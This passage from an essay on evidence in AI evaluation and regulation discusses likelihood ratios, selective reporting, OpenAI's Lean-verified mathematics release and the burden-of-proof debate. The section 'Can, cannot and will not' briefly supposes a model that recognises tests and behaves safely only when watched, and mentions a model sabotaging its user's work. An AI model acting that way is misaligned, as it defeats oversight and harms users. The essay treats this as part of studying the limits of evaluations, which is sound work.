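A developer with five passes would normally say so, so a reader who knows of five tests but hears about only one pass has reason to suspect that the others went badly. Even a ratio of 1.2 may then be too high. Usually the reader does not know how many tests there were. A reader who thinks one test and five tests equally likely should use a ratio of about 1.7.

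Defenders of the criteria can reply that outsiders rarely have the numbers these calculations need. Estimating the 0.9 and the 0.3 requires validation studies, and only the developer can say how many tests it ran. Without this information, the result may still be evidence, but outsiders don't know how strong it is. They can guess from similar tests and the developer's record, but those who trust the developer will guess differently from those who don't, and neither group can show that the other is wrong. If the result meets the criteria, both groups have a way to agree on it without first settling whether to trust the developer.

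Strict rules also have a practical advantage. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments to US agencies, discusses information capture, in which regulated companies use the volume and technical complexity of information to gain control over decisions. An agency that took every weak result at face value would be vulnerable to this. If a company ran ten sets of five tests and reported only one result from each, a pass, the agency would multiply ten ratios of 3 and get about 59,000, when the correct figure is about 6. Courts exclude some relevant evidence, such as much hearsay, partly because jurors may give it too much weight. An agency could likewise refuse to rely on undisclosed tests while accepting that they have some value as evidence.

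### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

A computer-checked proof is a good test of whether transparency is always necessary. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the conjecture is roughly that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation.

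The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that nearly all of OpenAI's proofs had apparently not yet been understood by any human. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

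A person who distrusts OpenAI and does not know what prompt it used or how many attempts failed can still run the checker and establish that the proof is correct. The second premise is false for this claim, because outsiders do not need to know how the producer obtained the result.

Readers need the proof file, and they need to know that it proves the announced theorem. Xena gives a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false because it lets the numbers be zero. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

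A committee of physicists met this problem when it reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, exists. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, and that the difficulty is in judging whether it proves the announced theorem. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed. A benchmark has to match its construct in much the same way that a formal statement has to match a claim, so the validity of a result can be in question even when the grader is perfect.

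Claims about the AI model need much more disclosure than claims about the theorem.

| Claim | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| The conjecture is true | The formal statement, the proof file and a computer |
| A model found the proof without human help | The prompts, the full logs and a reason to trust that they are complete |
| The model would find it again | Access to the model |
| The model solves a certain share of such problems | A list of every problem attempted and how OpenAI chose them |

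The final proof file could be exactly the same whether or not a mathematician supplied the key idea in the prompt, so it is almost no evidence of whether the model worked unaided. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* adds that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. But *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Outsiders could not try those prompts on the same model either, because OpenAI had not released it (Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

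OpenAI published figures on how many problems it had attempted. Leech and colleagues put the total at about 4,000, so the 372 in the release are about 9% of them. They add that OpenAI described only 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which would be about 6% of the total. An earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%. Both rates may be right if the earlier problems were easier, so readers need to know how OpenAI chose them.

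AGMAI, a group of mathematicians advising AI companies, had asked for this kind of information a week before the release. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) says that companies should publish the model's name, the prompts, the time and the estimated cost for each result. For large releases, they should also say how they chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

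The roughly 3,600 unsolved problems do not make the proofs any less likely to be correct. Selective reporting weakened the pass in the earlier example because an incapable model passes each test 30% of the time. If an incapable model passed only once in a million attempts, a single pass would have a ratio of 900,000, and a pass selected from five tests would still have a ratio of about 200,000. A sound proof checker almost never passes a false proof, so the number of hidden failures affects the estimate of the model's success rate but barely changes how likely the theorem is to be true.

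The release also shows how a claim can change from testimony into public evidence. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. Most readers had only the company's word for this until two weeks later, when they could check many of the proofs themselves.

### Can, cannot and will not

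One verified success may be enough to show that a model can do something. Showing that it cannot is harder, because the claim covers every prompt, tool and budget that anyone might try, and testers can try only some of them. Similarly, in mathematics a single counterexample refutes a general statement, but a million confirming cases do not prove it. Mathematicians can settle the matter with a proof, but evaluators have no comparable way to rule out an ability in a large language model.

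The success has to be real, and it supports only a claim no broader than what it shows. A program that only stores the answers to a test gets full marks but fails any new question, so its score shows no general skill. A narrow claim can still be alarming enough to concern a regulator. If a model has written one working attack on a power company's computers, the regulator does not need to know how well the model would do on other attacks.

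Failures are also evidence, but it takes many of them to rule out even a small chance of success. If a model fails all 100 independent attempts at an attack, its success rate could be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, someone who made another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Bringing the upper limit down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row. That limit would apply only to the prompts and tools in the test, and better elicitation might raise the rate.

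Poor elicitation can make a failed test much weaker evidence of incapability. In the earlier example, a capable model fails with probability 0.1 and an incapable one with probability 0.7, so a failure favours incapability by a likelihood ratio of 7. If a poor prompt makes the capable model fail with probability 0.6, the ratio drops to about 1.2. Selective reporting can also weaken this evidence. A developer that wants its model to look harmless could run five tests and report only a failure, which would reduce the ratio from 7 to about 2.4.

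Showing that a model will not do something it can do is harder still. If a model recognised every test and behaved exactly like a safe model during tests, each result would be equally likely from either model. The likelihood ratio would be 1, and even ten thousand clean results would not help to tell them apart. Real models do not recognise every test, so clean results provide some evidence, but reducing the remaining doubt requires other evidence, such as records of real use or studies of the model's internal workings. By contrast, one genuine case of a model sabotaging its user's work shows that it sometimes does so.

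### How much evidence regulation needs

This asymmetry makes standards of evidence contentious in AI policy, because the most consequential decisions often depend on whether a model is safe enough to release. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. Their concern is reasonable, because a strict rule against a risk that turns out to be minor can impose large costs and be hard to repeal.

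Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard can make the missing evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of the information about their own models and have little reason to publish what makes them look bad. Some harms also get less study because they are hard to measure. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with those that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation. They point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had company ties that were not disclosed in it.

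They also argue that a good record is weak evidence about harms that have not happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine successful flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Nine successes in nine flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% at the 95% confidence level.

Casper and colleagues' proposal depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 aims, including registration of models, third-party risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. When they compared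 seven jurisdictions in February 2025, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had each fully met only one aim, by setting up a government AI institute. The audits that Illinois has since made compulsory from 2028 are process regulation of the kind they wanted.

Casper and colleagues' comparison with tobacco shows that an industry can misuse a call for evidence, but it does not show that any particular call is dishonest. By 1965, when a doctor told the US Congress that there was not enough evidence to act against smoking, many studies had already linked it to lung cancer. Evidence on some AI risks, such as loss of human control, is still much less complete. Reports also cost money and can lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers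 they were needed.

The two sides agree on more than they first seem to, and still disagree mainly about how strong the evidence must be before governments restrict what developers may do. By July 2025 Bommasani, the same co-authors and three others, who listed their company positions, were warning that industries had used demands for evidence to justify inaction. They pointed out that what counts as credible evidence varies between fields. Health policy relies mostly on trials and observational data, while economic policy also uses theoretical forecasts. They wanted governments to encourage tests before release, require more public disclosure and protect independent researchers from legal action. Under their proposals, testers would say whether the developer had paid them and whether they were free to publish unfavourable findings.

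In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim defends using imperfect tests for now, arguing that even bad evaluations give some information and are much better than the common alternative of making policy without evidence. The likelihood ratio supports this view as long as readers know roughly how weak the evidence is. A reader who doesn't account for selective reporting of a pass raises their estimate from 50% to 75% instead of 55%, and may make a worse decision than someone who never saw the result. Manheim partly anticipates this objection, saying that bad evaluations help most when their users understand what the test covers. Manheim also wants clear rules about what companies must do with the results, since information that changes nobody's actions formally has no value.

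### Who has to prove what

Some campaigners for strict AI regulation think evaluations can do harm even when the tests are good. In their view, letting developers release a model unless outside testers find a danger puts the burden of proof on the public. They think developers should have to show that their work will not cause a catastrophe. They add that evaluators depend on companies for access, and that passing a test can reassure policymakers even if failing it would have had no legal consequences.

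The asymmetry between success and failure gives this argument some force. Because tests can miss abilities, a rule that requires outsiders to prove danger will let some dangerous models through. But supporters of evaluation point out that many legal systems allow an activity until a law forbids it, so somebody has to persuade legislators first, and test results help. Governments can also enforce a safety law more easily if people already know how to run the tests. US drug regulation developed gradually in this way. In 1938 Congress required evidence that new drugs were safe, and in 1962 it required evidence that they worked, in both cases after public scandals.

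If developers bore the whole burden of proof and had to show safety beyond reasonable doubt, current tests would not be enough for the most capable models, and the rule would amount to a ban. Some supporters of the rule want that. Those who don't would have to say how much risk is acceptable, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Suppose a regulator thinks that allowing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one. It should restrict any model that is more than 10% likely to be dangerous. It thinks a new model is 8% likely to be dangerous, and a campaign group then reports that the model has passed a hacking test that dangerous models are three times as likely to pass as harmless ones. If this was the group's only test, the probability rises to 21% and the regulator should restrict the model. If the group ran five tests and would have reported any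 pass, the probability rises only to about 9.5%, and the regulator should not restrict the model on this evidence alone. The regulator therefore needs to ask the group how many tests it ran.
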